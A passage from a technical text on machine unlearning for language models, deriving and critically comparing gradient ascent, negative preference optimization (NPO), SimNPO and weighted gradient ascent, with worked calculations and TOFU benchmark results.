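Gradient ascent makes its largest updates on text that the model has already forgotten. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead makes smaller updates on an answer as that answer becomes less likely than it was before unlearning.

### From preference pairs to a single unwanted answer

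NPO comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training chatbots on human judgements. Each training example has a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that people preferred and an answer $y_l$ that they rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives every answer $y$ an implicit reward of $\beta\log r(y)$. Here $r(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The sigmoid function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. Training raises this probability, so the loss is its negative logarithm, which Zhang and colleagues scale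 by $1/\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log r(y_w)-\beta\log r(y_l)\big)\right]$$

An unlearning task supplies only rejected answers, namely the forget set. A developer could pair each one with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, but models trained that way tend to give the same reply to commonsense questions. Zhang and colleagues instead delete the preferred answer's term and double the scale:

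$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\log r(y)\big)\right]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\big(1+r(y)^{\beta}\big)\right]$$

The two forms are equal because $-\log\sigma(-t)=\log(1+e^{t})$. Deleting the term is equivalent to comparing the forget-set answer with an imaginary preferred answer whose probability never changes, because such an answer has zero reward.

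The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes $\beta$ in DPO as the balance between earning reward and staying near the reference model, with a larger $\beta$ keeping the model closer. In NPO, $\beta$ determines how far an answer's probability must fall before the gradient lowering it weakens, and a larger $\beta$ again keeps the model closer to where it started.

### Gradient ascent with a fading weight

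For a single answer, write $r$ for $r(y)$. The reference model is frozen, so $\nabla\log r=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Writing $r^\beta$ as $e^{\beta\log r}$ and applying the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^\beta\right)=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\log r=\underbrace{\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}}_{W}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

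The last factor is the gradient of the gradient-ascent loss for the same answer, so NPO is gradient ascent with each example multiplied by an adaptive weight $W$. The scale is doubled so that $W=1$ at the start, when $r=1$, which makes NPO's first step exactly a gradient-ascent step. As $r$ falls to zero, so does $W$. If an answer becomes more likely than in the reference model, $W$ rises above 1 but never above 2.

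With $\beta=0.1$, a common value in preference training, the weight declines slowly. When $\log r=-10$, the answer is about 22,000 times less likely than before, and

$$W=\frac{2e^{-1}}{1+e^{-1}}\approx 0.54$$

At $\log r=-50$ the weight is about 0.013, so NPO has almost stopped lowering the answer's probability. $\log r$ sums the changes over all the tokens in an answer, so long texts reach such values sooner than short ones. Until the log-ratio approaches $-1/\beta$, NPO behaves much like gradient ascent, which its critics cite as a weakness.

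The table below uses the earlier toy example, in which the possible answers are the correct genre of Carmen Montenegro's books and three wrong ones, with the same starting probabilities and learning rate. The calculation uses $\beta=1$ because the weight on a one-token answer would hardly change with $\beta=0.1$.

| Step | Correct token under gradient ascent | Correct token under NPO | NPO weight |
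|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.089 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.000002 | 0.035 | 0.07 |

After 100 steps of NPO, the probability would still be about 0.001. If a retrained model would give the correct token a probability of 0.1, gradient ascent passes that value between two steps, while NPO stays within a factor of three of it from step 5 to step 8. NPO then keeps lowering the probability, because its loss doesn't depend on the retrained model, but stopping a step or two late does much less harm than with gradient ascent.

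With only one forget example and very small steps, NPO would follow the same path as gradient ascent at a decreasing speed, and its weight would only act as automatic early stopping. With many examples, each has its own weight, so the direction of the combined update changes too. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* tested whether this matters on the 5% TOFU task with $\beta=1$. The average weight dropped rapidly from 1 to 0. Early in the run, the larger weights tended to fall on examples whose unlearning did little harm to retained data. Early stopping alone would not give this benefit, but the same examples often contributed little to forgetting. Some examples that could have been unlearned with almost no harm to retained data also received weights that were too small, while some whose unlearning was harmful received weights of 0.4 to 0.6.

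The weight applies to the whole answer, so if a few tokens have become very improbable, the push on all the others weakens too, including any that still reveal the fact. For an individual token with probability $p$, Yin and colleagues show that the push fades in proportion to $p^\beta$ in the models they examined. With $\beta=0.1$, a token has to become a million times less likely before the push on it falls to a quarter of its earlier strength.

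### The limit of small β

NPO turns into gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero. For the gradient this is immediate, since $r^\beta$ tends to 1 for any fixed $r>0$, and $W$ tends to $2/(1+1)=1$. For the loss itself, let $R=\log r$, subtract the starting value $\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2$, and expand in powers of $\beta$:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta R}\right)-\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2=R+\frac{\beta R^2}{4}+\dots$$

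Only $R$ remains in the limit. It equals $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ minus a constant that depends on the reference model, so it is the gradient-ascent loss up to that constant.

The NPO loss starts at $\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2$ and cannot fall below zero, so the most it can fall during training is 1.4 for $\beta=1$, 13.9 for $\beta=0.1$ and 139 for $\beta=0.01$. As $\beta$ shrinks, this maximum drop grows until the lower bound no longer constrains training. The bound comes from the 1 inside $\log(1+r^\beta)$. Without the 1, the loss would be $2\log r$, which is gradient ascent at double strength.

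The correction $\beta R^2/4$ is small compared with $R$ only while $|R|$ is well below $4/\beta$, so with a larger $\beta$, NPO stops resembling gradient ascent at a smaller $|R|$. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* compared $\beta=0.1$, 1 and 2 on TOFU and found that NPO's effects on the model were smaller and ended sooner with a larger $\beta$.

### Logarithmic drift instead of linear

The theorem that gives gradient ascent a linear rate of divergence also covers NPO. For the same logistic regression with $n_f$ forget examples, and with a learning rate $\eta$ of at most 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps

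$$C_1\sqrt{n_f}\,\log\left(C_2\frac{\eta t}{n_f}+1\right)\leq\left\|\theta^{(t)}-\theta_{\text{init}}\right\|_{X^\top X}\leq C_1\sqrt{n_f}\,\log\left(C_3\frac{\eta t}{n_f}+1\right)$$

The constants differ from those in the bound for gradient ascent, and the proof shows that $C_1$ is $1/\beta$.

A short calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Let $s$ be the distance that the model's score on one forget example has moved in the direction of forgetting. Under gradient ascent, $s$ grows by a roughly constant amount $a$ per step, so $s\approx at$. NPO multiplies each step by $W$. Once the label is unlikely, each unit of $s$ takes about one unit off its log-probability, and the weight lies between $e^{-\beta s}$ and $2e^{-\beta s}$. Using the smaller value,

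$$\frac{ds}{dt}=a\,e^{-\beta s}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad s=\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+\beta a t)$$

The next table uses this formula with $a=0.1$.

| Steps | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.6 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 46 |

With $\beta=1$, NPO would take about 220,000 steps to cover the distance that gradient ascent covers in 100. This is what Zhang and colleagues mean when they call NPO's divergence exponentially slower. With $\beta=0.1$, however, NPO would take only about 170 steps, so its advantage is modest over the first few hundred steps, though enormous in the long run.

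The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, whereas AdamW divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. In a run of a few dozen steps, the large early gradients keep that average high, so NPO's updates should still shrink. In a run of many thousands of steps, the average would shrink too, and the division would cancel much of the slowdown. The result also does not necessarily hold for other weighted losses. *IMU* (2025), which weights the forget examples differently, derives bounds on drift for gradient ascent, NPO and its own method, but notes that these bounds do not strictly rank the three by speed.

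### What the lower bound does not guarantee

Discussions of NPO often run together three properties: a bounded loss, a fading gradient and parameters that converge. NPO has only the first two.

The loss is bounded below by zero because $\log(1+r^\beta)$ is never negative. It is also bounded above for any given answer, because no probability can exceed 1 and so $r$ cannot exceed $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. When an answer is far less likely than in the reference model, the loss is approximately $\frac{2}{\beta}r^\beta$, which goes to zero as $r$ does. Gu and colleagues argue instead that the NPO loss grows without limit in this regime, as gradient ascent's does. They observed severe damage in models that NPO had trained on hazardous biology text, but an unbounded loss cannot be the cause. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also calls NPO unbounded, while arguing that the forget and retain losses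 should be similar in size. The concern about size has some basis, because with $\beta=0.1$ the NPO loss starts at 13.9, well above an ordinary per-token loss. However, the updates depend on gradients, not loss values.

The gradient fades because $W$ shrinks exponentially as the log-ratio grows in magnitude. A lower bound on the loss alone does not ensure this. For example, $|u|$ has a minimum of zero, but its slope keeps the same magnitude until it reaches that minimum.

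The parameters, however, do not converge when NPO is the only loss. The loss reaches its lower bound only when the answer's probability is exactly zero, which a softmax over finite logits never produces, so moving the parameters further can always reduce the loss slightly. The theorem shows this for logistic regression, where its lower bound on the distance also grows without limit. After many steps, step $t$ moves the score by about $1/(\beta t)$. These steps shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, as $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ does. Zhang and colleagues accept this and think some divergence is probably unavoidable in any method that tries to reverse training.

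If the objective includes a retain term, the model can stop changing during training, because the forget gradient fades until it balances the retain gradient, which does not fade. Yin and colleagues argue that the retain term then largely determines where the model stops, and that extra epochs do not move this point. They measured the gap in log-probability between the correct token and its strongest competitor at the most uncertain position of each forgotten answer. On the 10% TOFU task with Llama-3.2-1B, the average gap was −2.0 after NPO and −4.0 in the retrained model. By this measure, NPO stopped short of the retrained model, as it also did with the 3B and 8B models.

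Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, calculate the resting point for linear regression with a retain term and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With a single forget example, their formula for the difference between the NPO model's prediction on that example and the retrained model's reduces to

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\kappa w}{1-\kappa w}\,e$$

Here $e$ is the retrained model's error on the forget example, $w$ is the NPO weight at the retrained model, and $\kappa$ combines the strength of the forgetting term with how distinctive the example is compared with the retain set. The formula holds for $\kappa w<1$ and treats the weight as fixed. If $\kappa=0.5$, GradDiff ($w=1$) ends with twice the retrained model's error, and NPO with $w=0.2$ ends with 11% more than the retrained model's error. NPO's smaller weight reduces the overshoot, but some remains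 unless the retrained model predicts the example perfectly.

NPO forgets too much in this linear setting, whereas it forgot too little in the language models. A plausible explanation is that in linear regression, full training on the retain set alone already leads to the retrained model, so any additional push to forget introduces error. In a language model, a few epochs on retained text do not cause forgetting, so the forgetting term has to. Balancing the forgetting and retain terms does not produce the retrained model in either case.

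### A small classification experiment

Zhang and colleagues also tested NPO in the synthetic experiment in which gradient ascent matched the retrained model on the forget examples but drifted from it on the retain examples. They drew the 200 forget and 1,000 retain examples from two 16-dimensional Gaussian distributions. In the main version, the two groups had different centres, and the rules that generated their labels pointed in opposite directions. Label 1 was more common in the forget set and label 0 in the retain set. The model passed each input through a fixed random layer, and training changed only the weights after it.

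Every method started from the model trained on all the data and ran for 2,000 steps. The researchers then measured how far the unlearned model's predictions were from the retrained model's, separately on the forget set and the retain set. They used KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they match. Before unlearning, the distance was 1.70 on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain set, so a good method had to lower the first without raising the second.

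Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO all brought the forget distance below 0.005 within 1,200 steps, but replacing the forget labels with coin flips did not. Under gradient ascent, the retain distance kept drifting even with a retain term added. Under NPO with the same retain term, it rose slowly and then levelled off, so the forgetting loss must account for the difference. The retain distance also levelled off under DPO with a retain term, using random labels as the preferred answers.

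The learning rates, which the researchers tuned separately for each method, make the result more convincing. In the main version, NPO levelled off even at a rate ten times that of gradient ascent. In a second version, where the forget and retain inputs came from the same distribution, its rate was 500 times higher. Because different rates make step-by-step comparison unfair, it is better to compare the retain distance each method reached for a given forget distance. By this standard, NPO with a retain term did best, and among methods that used no retain data, NPO beat gradient ascent. When the researchers lowered $\beta$, NPO's path moved towards that of gradient ascent, as expected from the limit.

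With only two labels, any probability taken from one must go to the other. The experiment can therefore test whether the unlearned model drifts from the retrained model, but it cannot show whether a language model would keep writing sensible sentences.

### How far the model should move

A greater distance from the original model on the forget set does not necessarily mean better forgetting, although some earlier methods included a term that maximized it. Zhang and colleagues measured this distance as the KL divergence between the original and unlearned models' predictions on forgotten data. On the 10% TOFU task, it exploded under gradient ascent, with or without a retain term. Under NPO, it grew much more slowly and stabilized at a moderate level after several epochs. NPO's forget quality also reached a plateau instead of peaking and then collapsing.

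The classification experiment showed the same pattern. The best combinations of forget and retain distance occurred when the model had moved moderately far from the original on the forget set. Gradient ascent did worse after 1,200 steps, when it had moved the model much further, and training on coin-flip labels did worse because it had moved the model too little.

These methods differ in more than distance, so comparing them doesn't prove that a moderate distance causes better unlearning. There is an independent reason to expect it, because the goal is to match a retrained model, which is itself only a finite distance from the original. The retrained model gets the names and dates wrong but can still write a sentence about an author. An unlearned model that keeps moving beyond that distance is no longer approaching the retrained one. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that after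 NPO with a retain term, their models' answers to forget-set questions kept the form of the original answers but changed the facts.

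## Reference-model bias and the SimNPO variant

NPO weakens its updates on an answer as the answer's probability falls below its value at the start of unlearning. But the goal is to reach the probability the answer would have in a retrained model, and some answers start much further from that value than others. Fan and colleagues call this problem reference-model bias. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the reference model and corrects for answer length.

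### Two objections to the reference model

The first objection is that NPO divides its updates poorly among the forget examples. NPO lowers its loss by making each answer much less likely than it was in the reference model. The reference model gives some answers high probability and others low probability, so the same relative drop can leave one answer well memorized and push another far past the point of forgetting. Fan and colleagues conclude that NPO keeps updating on examples the model had barely memorized and updates too little on those it had memorized strongly.

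As a made-up example, suppose an answer counts as forgotten when its log-probability reaches −60. A strongly memorized answer starts at −1 and a weakly memorized one at −50. With $\beta=0.1$, NPO's weight at the target is about 0.005 for the first answer, which has fallen by 59, and 0.54 for the second, which has fallen by 10. NPO has almost stopped pushing the first answer down before it reaches the target, but it pushes the second past the target at about half strength. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *CALIBURN* and add that a frozen reference becomes less informative as the model moves away from it.

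The second objection is that NPO starts out as gradient ascent, because every weight is 1 at the first step. On the 5% TOFU task, Fan and colleagues found that the weights varied widely during the first epoch but most were still close to 1. Model utility also dropped more in the early epochs with NPO than with SimNPO.

These objections conflict if both are meant to describe the first step. Fan and colleagues argue that a high reference probability makes NPO's weight small, but this holds only when comparing answers with the same current probability. At the first step the current model is the reference model, so a strongly memorized answer gets the same weight as any other. The bias in the weights appears only later, as the answers' probabilities fall.

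Equal weights don't produce equal updates. As under gradient ascent, each token's update is multiplied by $1-p$, which is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.85 for one with a probability of 0.15. NPO's initial update to the logit of the less likely token is therefore 85 times larger. The allocation is uneven from the start, but early on the gradient-ascent update causes this, and NPO's weight does not correct it at that point. The claim in the published NeurIPS 2025 abstract, that the reference model could cause these effects, is a little more cautious than the preprint's.

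Fan and colleagues also link the first objection to length. They cite work on preference training which observed that reference models tend to write longer answers of lower quality, and infer that long answers may be easier to unlearn. When they split the 5% TOFU forget set at its median answer length, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half.

This is weak evidence. Both p-values are far above the 0.05 threshold, so the test found no difference from the retrained model in either half. With 100 questions per half, they correspond to maximum gaps of about 0.11 and 0.09 between the cumulative curves, a difference of about two questions.

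### Deriving the SimNPO loss

The simplest way to remove the reference model would be to set its probability to zero in NPO's weight, but that only brings back gradient ascent:

$$\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+0}=2$$

The weight is now constant, however improbable the answer becomes. (Fan and colleagues give the constant as 1, which makes no difference to the argument.)

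They turned instead to SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, a variant of DPO without a reference model. SimPO replaces the reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Putting this reward into the NPO loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\gamma}\,\bar p^{\,\beta}\right)\right]$$

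Here $\bar p=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the per-token probability of the answer, and $\gamma\geq 0$ is a margin inherited from SimPO. Like NPO's loss, this one cannot fall below zero. Since $\log\bar p=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the chain rule gives the gradient for one answer:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\gamma}\bar p^{\,\beta}\right)=\underbrace{\frac{2e^{\gamma}\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+e^{\gamma}\bar p^{\,\beta}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}}_{W'}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

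SimNPO is therefore also gradient ascent with an adaptive weight, $W'$. As *LACUNA* (2026) points out, this weight depends on the current model's likelihood for the answer, whereas NPO's depends on the ratio of that likelihood to the reference model's.

On the 5% TOFU forget set, the average per-token probability was 0.99 in the original model and 0.15 in the retrained one. For a 20-token answer with $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=0$, the weights at these two values are

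$$W'(0.99)=\frac{2\times0.975}{1.975}\cdot\frac{1}{20}\approx0.049,\qquad W'(0.15)=\frac{2\times0.0087}{1.0087}\cdot\frac{1}{20}\approx0.0009$$

SimNPO gives an answer the model has memorized 57 times the weight of an answer it predicts no better than the retrained model does. NPO would give both answers a weight of 1 at the start of unlearning.

The factor $1/|y|$ gives each answer roughly the same influence on the update, regardless of length. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so without this factor an 80-token answer would contribute about four times as much as a 20-token one with similar token probabilities.

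SimNPO still has an implicit reference. If NPO used per-token probabilities and compared every answer with a fixed constant $c$, its weight would contain $(\bar p/c)^\beta$. Setting $c=e^{-\gamma/\beta}$ turns this into SimNPO's term, $e^{\gamma}\bar p^{\,\beta}$. When $\gamma=0$, $c=1$, so SimNPO in effect compares every answer with an imaginary model that predicts each token with certainty.

In SimPO, the margin $\gamma$ is how much the reward of the preferred answer should exceed that of the rejected one. Unlearning has no preferred answer, so raising $\gamma$ only lowers the constant $c$, which makes the loss keep reducing an answer's probability for longer. With $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=2.5$, $c$ is 0.45, and an answer that has already fallen to 0.15 gets seven times the weight it would with no margin. As $\gamma$ grows, $c$ approaches zero and the loss turns into length-weighted gradient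 ascent.

Fan and colleagues tried combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on the 5% TOFU task. Forget quality fell towards zero when $\beta$ was too small or $\gamma$ too large, which fits the algebra, since both keep the weight from shrinking. For any fixed $\beta$, a larger $\gamma$ also reduced utility. Setting $\gamma$ to zero consistently gave the best balance between forget quality and utility, and they made it the default.

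Papers define SimNPO differently. Fan and colleagues combine the forgetting loss with ordinary training on the retain set. *TULIP* (2026) does the same. It writes the margin as $\delta$ and uses $\gamma$ for the strength of the forgetting loss. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as having no explicit retain objective. A poor result for the forgetting loss alone is weak evidence of how the version with a retain term performs.

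### Forget sets that the model has only partly memorized

The most striking result against NPO comes from an experiment in which half the forget set was new to the model. Fan and colleagues split TOFU's 5% forget set in two, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the retain set plus one half, and then applied NPO and SimNPO to unlearn both halves.

| Measure | Before unlearning | After NPO | After SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
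| Forget quality, half used in training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, half never used | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

These differences are much larger than those between short and long answers. With 100 questions per half, a p-value that rounds to 0.00 means a gap of at least 0.25 between the curves, while a p-value of 0.70 means a gap of about 0.10. NPO failed to match the retrained model on the half that needed unlearning, and it lost more utility.

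The gradient suggests why. If tokens start with a probability of 0.99 in the half the model was trained on and 0.15 in the half it never learned, NPO initially pushes 85 times harder on the second half. SimNPO's weight is 57 times smaller for that half, which reduces the ratio to about 1.5. The calculation is rough because real answers mix predictable and surprising words, but it supports the objection better than the argument from NPO's weight alone does.

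The contrast in this experiment is extreme because the model had never been trained on the second half, which Fan and colleagues describe as weakly memorized. The right course was to leave that half alone. Such mixed requests could arise in practice if a publisher lists articles without knowing which ones a developer used. In the standard TOFU task, however, the model has seen every forget answer equally often.

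Before unlearning, the test found a difference between the original and retrained models on the second half (p = 0.01), although neither had been trained on it. Training on the first half may have changed the original model's answers to the second. If so, forget quality on the second half partly measures how well a method reverses that side effect.

### Markov chains in a small GPT-2

Fan and colleagues also built an artificial task in which they knew the correct probabilities. It used ten-state Markov chains, which are random sequences where each state depends only on the one before it. Retain chains mostly moved among states 1 to 3, chains in the first forget group among 4 to 6, and chains in the second among 7 to 9. At each step, a chain had a 20% chance of leaving its assigned states.

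They generated 10,000 retain sequences and 5,000 for each forget group, then trained a four-layer GPT-2 model to predict the next state. They ran unlearning for 50 steps and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the true transition probabilities. A larger divergence meant more forgetting on the forget chains and more damage on the retain chains.

In the first run, sequences in the second forget group had 5 states and all others had 20. The retrained model's divergence on the short sequences was 0.44. By the time NPO reached that value, it had damaged the retain chains more than SimNPO had. SimNPO's trade-off between forgetting and damage also differed less between the two lengths.

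In the second run, every sequence had 20 states, and the researchers left the second forget group out of the initial training. For the same damage to the retain chains, NPO showed a larger gap between the two forget groups than SimNPO did. Because all the sequences were equally long, dividing by length could not favour either group, so this run is the cleanest evidence that the reference model itself matters.

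The losses also differed in $\beta$, which Fan and colleagues chose by grid search, using 1.0 for NPO and 4 for SimNPO. Divided by 20 states, SimNPO's value is equivalent to only 0.2 for NPO, so SimNPO's weight fades more slowly for the same fall in probability. This setting could explain some of the difference between the methods.

### How answer length affects the time to forget

To compare speeds, Fan and colleagues make several simplifying assumptions. They take the reference probability to be close to 1, treat the per-token log-probability $u=\log\bar p$ as a single quantity that training moves directly, and approximate NPO's weight by $2e^{\beta|y|u}$. Under NPO, $u$ then follows

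$$\frac{du}{dt}=-2|y|\,e^{\beta|y|u}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad u(t)=-\frac{1}{\beta|y|}\log\left(1+2\beta|y|^2t\right)$$

With learning rate $\eta$, the number of steps needed to bring the per-token probability down to $\epsilon$ is

$$T_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{(1/\epsilon)^{\beta|y|}-1}{2\beta|y|^2\eta}\;\approx\;\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{2|y|\eta}$$

The approximation on the right holds when $\beta|y|$ is small. They conclude from it that NPO forgets long answers faster than short ones, and so cannot unlearn both to the same extent at the same time. The same calculation for SimNPO gives $T=\frac{(1/\epsilon)^\beta-1}{2\beta\eta}$, which does not depend on $|y|$.

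However, $\beta|y|$ is often not small. With the common choice $\beta=0.1$, it is 4 for a 40-token answer. The table shows the time to forget relative to a 10-token answer, first from the approximation and then from the full formula. The targets are per-token probabilities of 0.5, the value Fan and colleagues use, and 0.15, the retrained model's average on TOFU.

| Answer length | NPO, small-$\beta$ approximation | NPO, full formula, $\epsilon=0.5$ | NPO, full formula, $\epsilon=0.15$ | SimNPO |
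|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 tokens | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 40 tokens | 0.25 | 0.94 | 22 | 1 |
| 80 tokens | 0.13 | 4.0 | about 11,000 | 1 |

NPO unlearns long answers faster at first because they have larger gradients. It then slows down much more on them, because the drop in their total log-probability soon makes the weight tiny. Under the full formula, long answers take longer than short ones to reach the retrained model's level, which is the reverse of what Fan and colleagues conclude.

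Their main point holds in a weaker form. NPO's time to forget depends on answer length, unlike SimNPO's, but whether longer answers take more or less time depends on $\beta$ and on how far the probability has to fall. The formula also treats each answer separately, whereas in a real model an update on one answer changes the others. Over the whole 5% TOFU forget set, the two methods moved away from the original model at similar, roughly logarithmic rates.

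### Length normalization or the missing reference?

SimNPO removes NPO's reference model and adds length normalization, and an experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that length normalization accounts for much of the gain. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO with a retain term becomes GradDiff, and SimNPO becomes a version of GradDiff that divides each answer's forget gradient by its length. Neither limit has a reference model or a fading weight, so they differ only in length normalization. On the 5% TOFU task, the length-normalized version had much better forget quality than plain GradDiff. Fan and colleagues say this explains why SimNPO achieves better forget quality than NPO.

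The algebra supports the same conclusion for forget sets that the model has memorized evenly. On TOFU, the original model's per-token probability is about 0.99, so replacing it with SimNPO's implicit 1 hardly changes the weight. For a 25-token answer, NPO with $\beta=0.1$ and SimNPO with $\beta=2.5$ have nearly the same weight except for the constant $1/25$. The weights diverge for shorter and longer answers because SimNPO normalizes by length. The second objection to NPO is also weaker than it appears, because SimNPO's weight on well-memorized text starts at almost exactly $1/|y|$, which makes its first steps length-weighted gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues' own measurements fit this, with SimNPO giving larger weights to shorter answers in the first two epochs and more uniform weights later.

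Length normalization cannot fully explain SimNPO's results, because forget quality fell towards zero when $\beta$ was too small. SimNPO also needs a gradient weight that shrinks as the model forgets a response. A direct test would add a third method, a version of NPO that keeps the reference model but divides the log-ratio by response length. If that method matched SimNPO on TOFU but failed on the half-memorized forget set, length normalization would explain SimNPO's gain on TOFU, and removing the reference model would explain its gain on the half-memorized set.

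Tuning complicates the comparison further. For the 5% TOFU task, Fan and colleagues searched retain coefficients $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO and from 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO. They trained NPO for up to 20 epochs and SimNPO for 10. Dividing by length shrinks SimNPO's forget gradient, so a smaller $\lambda$ makes sense, but the balance between forgetting and retaining may also have differed between the two methods.

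Zhao and colleagues offer some theoretical support for focusing on the weights. In their analysis of linear regression, the formulas for how far NPO and SimNPO end up from the retrained model differ only in the matrix of example weights. The reference model affects the outcome only through those weights, which can also change with $\beta$.

### Later comparisons and criticisms

Several later papers accept the diagnosis. *IMU* cites reference-model bias as a reason to weight examples by their estimated influence on the model instead. *BalDRO* (2026), which reviews gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, likewise describes easy samples as unlearned too much and difficult ones as unlearned too little. Neither paper tests whether the reference model is the cause.

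SimNPO does not consistently outperform NPO in independent comparisons. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials on TOFU, and SimNPO ranked above NPO when the overall score included privacy and below it otherwise. *Unlearning That Lasts* tested both on 100 questions about little-known historical facts, such as details of the Cod Wars, that Llama-3.2-3B had learned in pre-training. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model answered every rewording of the question incorrectly. The model answered at least one rewording correctly for 76% of the questions before unlearning, 6% after NPO and 32% after SimNPO.

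SimNPO also harmed the model's general writing more than NPO did in that test. A judge model compared replies to ordinary instructions before and after unlearning, with 0.5 meaning equal quality. NPO's model scored 0.27 and SimNPO's 0.10, and SimNPO's replies were far more repetitive. On a second dataset about famous people, with a different model, the two methods produced similar writing quality, and SimNPO made the model forget slightly more.

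The implicit reference of 1 may explain part of SimNPO's weak forgetting on the historical facts. A model can learn a fact in pre-training without giving a high probability to a particular wording of it. With $\beta=3.5$, an answer that starts at a per-token probability of 0.3 gets 3% of the weight of a perfectly memorized one. The low weight would not explain the damage to the model's writing, though, and the experiment did not test either effect separately.

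The opposite error can occur with answers that are easy to predict. Suppose a retrained model gives an answer a per-token probability of 0.6 because most of its words are common phrases. With $\beta=2.5$, SimNPO still applies 44% of its maximum weight at that probability, and so pushes the answer below the retrained model's level. Comparing a likelihood with a fixed constant cannot separate memorized text from text that any competent model would predict. Comparing it with NPO's reference model cannot either, since that model was trained on the forget set.

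Yang and colleagues also object that both methods apply a single weight to a whole answer. Their alternative weights each token based on the model's current confidence in it.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SimNPO still unlearns by driving the model away from its original state, which inevitably reduces its utility to some extent. The sample answers in their paper show that SimNPO can still fail badly. Asked about the writing style of the invented author Raven Marais, the models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO both repeated the word "running", as did a model trained with gradient ascent.

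## Other ways to limit the forgetting loss

NPO and SimNPO slow gradient ascent by multiplying the update for a whole answer by a factor that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Other methods restrain each token separately, give the model good answers to learn, cap the trained weights, or make the model forget only a few chosen words. Two methods avoid gradient ascent altogether.

### Weighting each token by its own probability

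*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* traces the excesses of gradient ascent to a single factor. Since $\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$, ascent divides the gradient of each token's probability by the probability itself. At $p=0.001$ this multiplies the gradient by 1,000. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) counteracts the factor with a power of the same probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WGA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,\log p_i\right],\qquad p_i=\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

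The optimizer treats the weight $p_i^\alpha$ as a constant, so the gradient for one token is $p^\alpha\nabla\log p$. This is also the gradient of $p^\alpha/\alpha$, so WGA in effect minimizes a power of the probability, which cannot fall below zero. The push on the correct token's logit is $p^\alpha(1-p)$. With $\alpha=5$, the paper's setting for the smaller TOFU tasks, this push peaks at $p=0.83$ and is close to zero when $p$ is below 0.1.

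WGA therefore fixes both the unbounded loss and the growing push without a reference model. However, its stopping level is the same for every token, regardless of what a retrained model would predict. A name that starts at a probability of 0.3 gets about a fortieth of the maximum push, even if that name is the fact to be forgotten.

Token-level NPO (TNPO) keeps the reference model but gives each token its own NPO weight:

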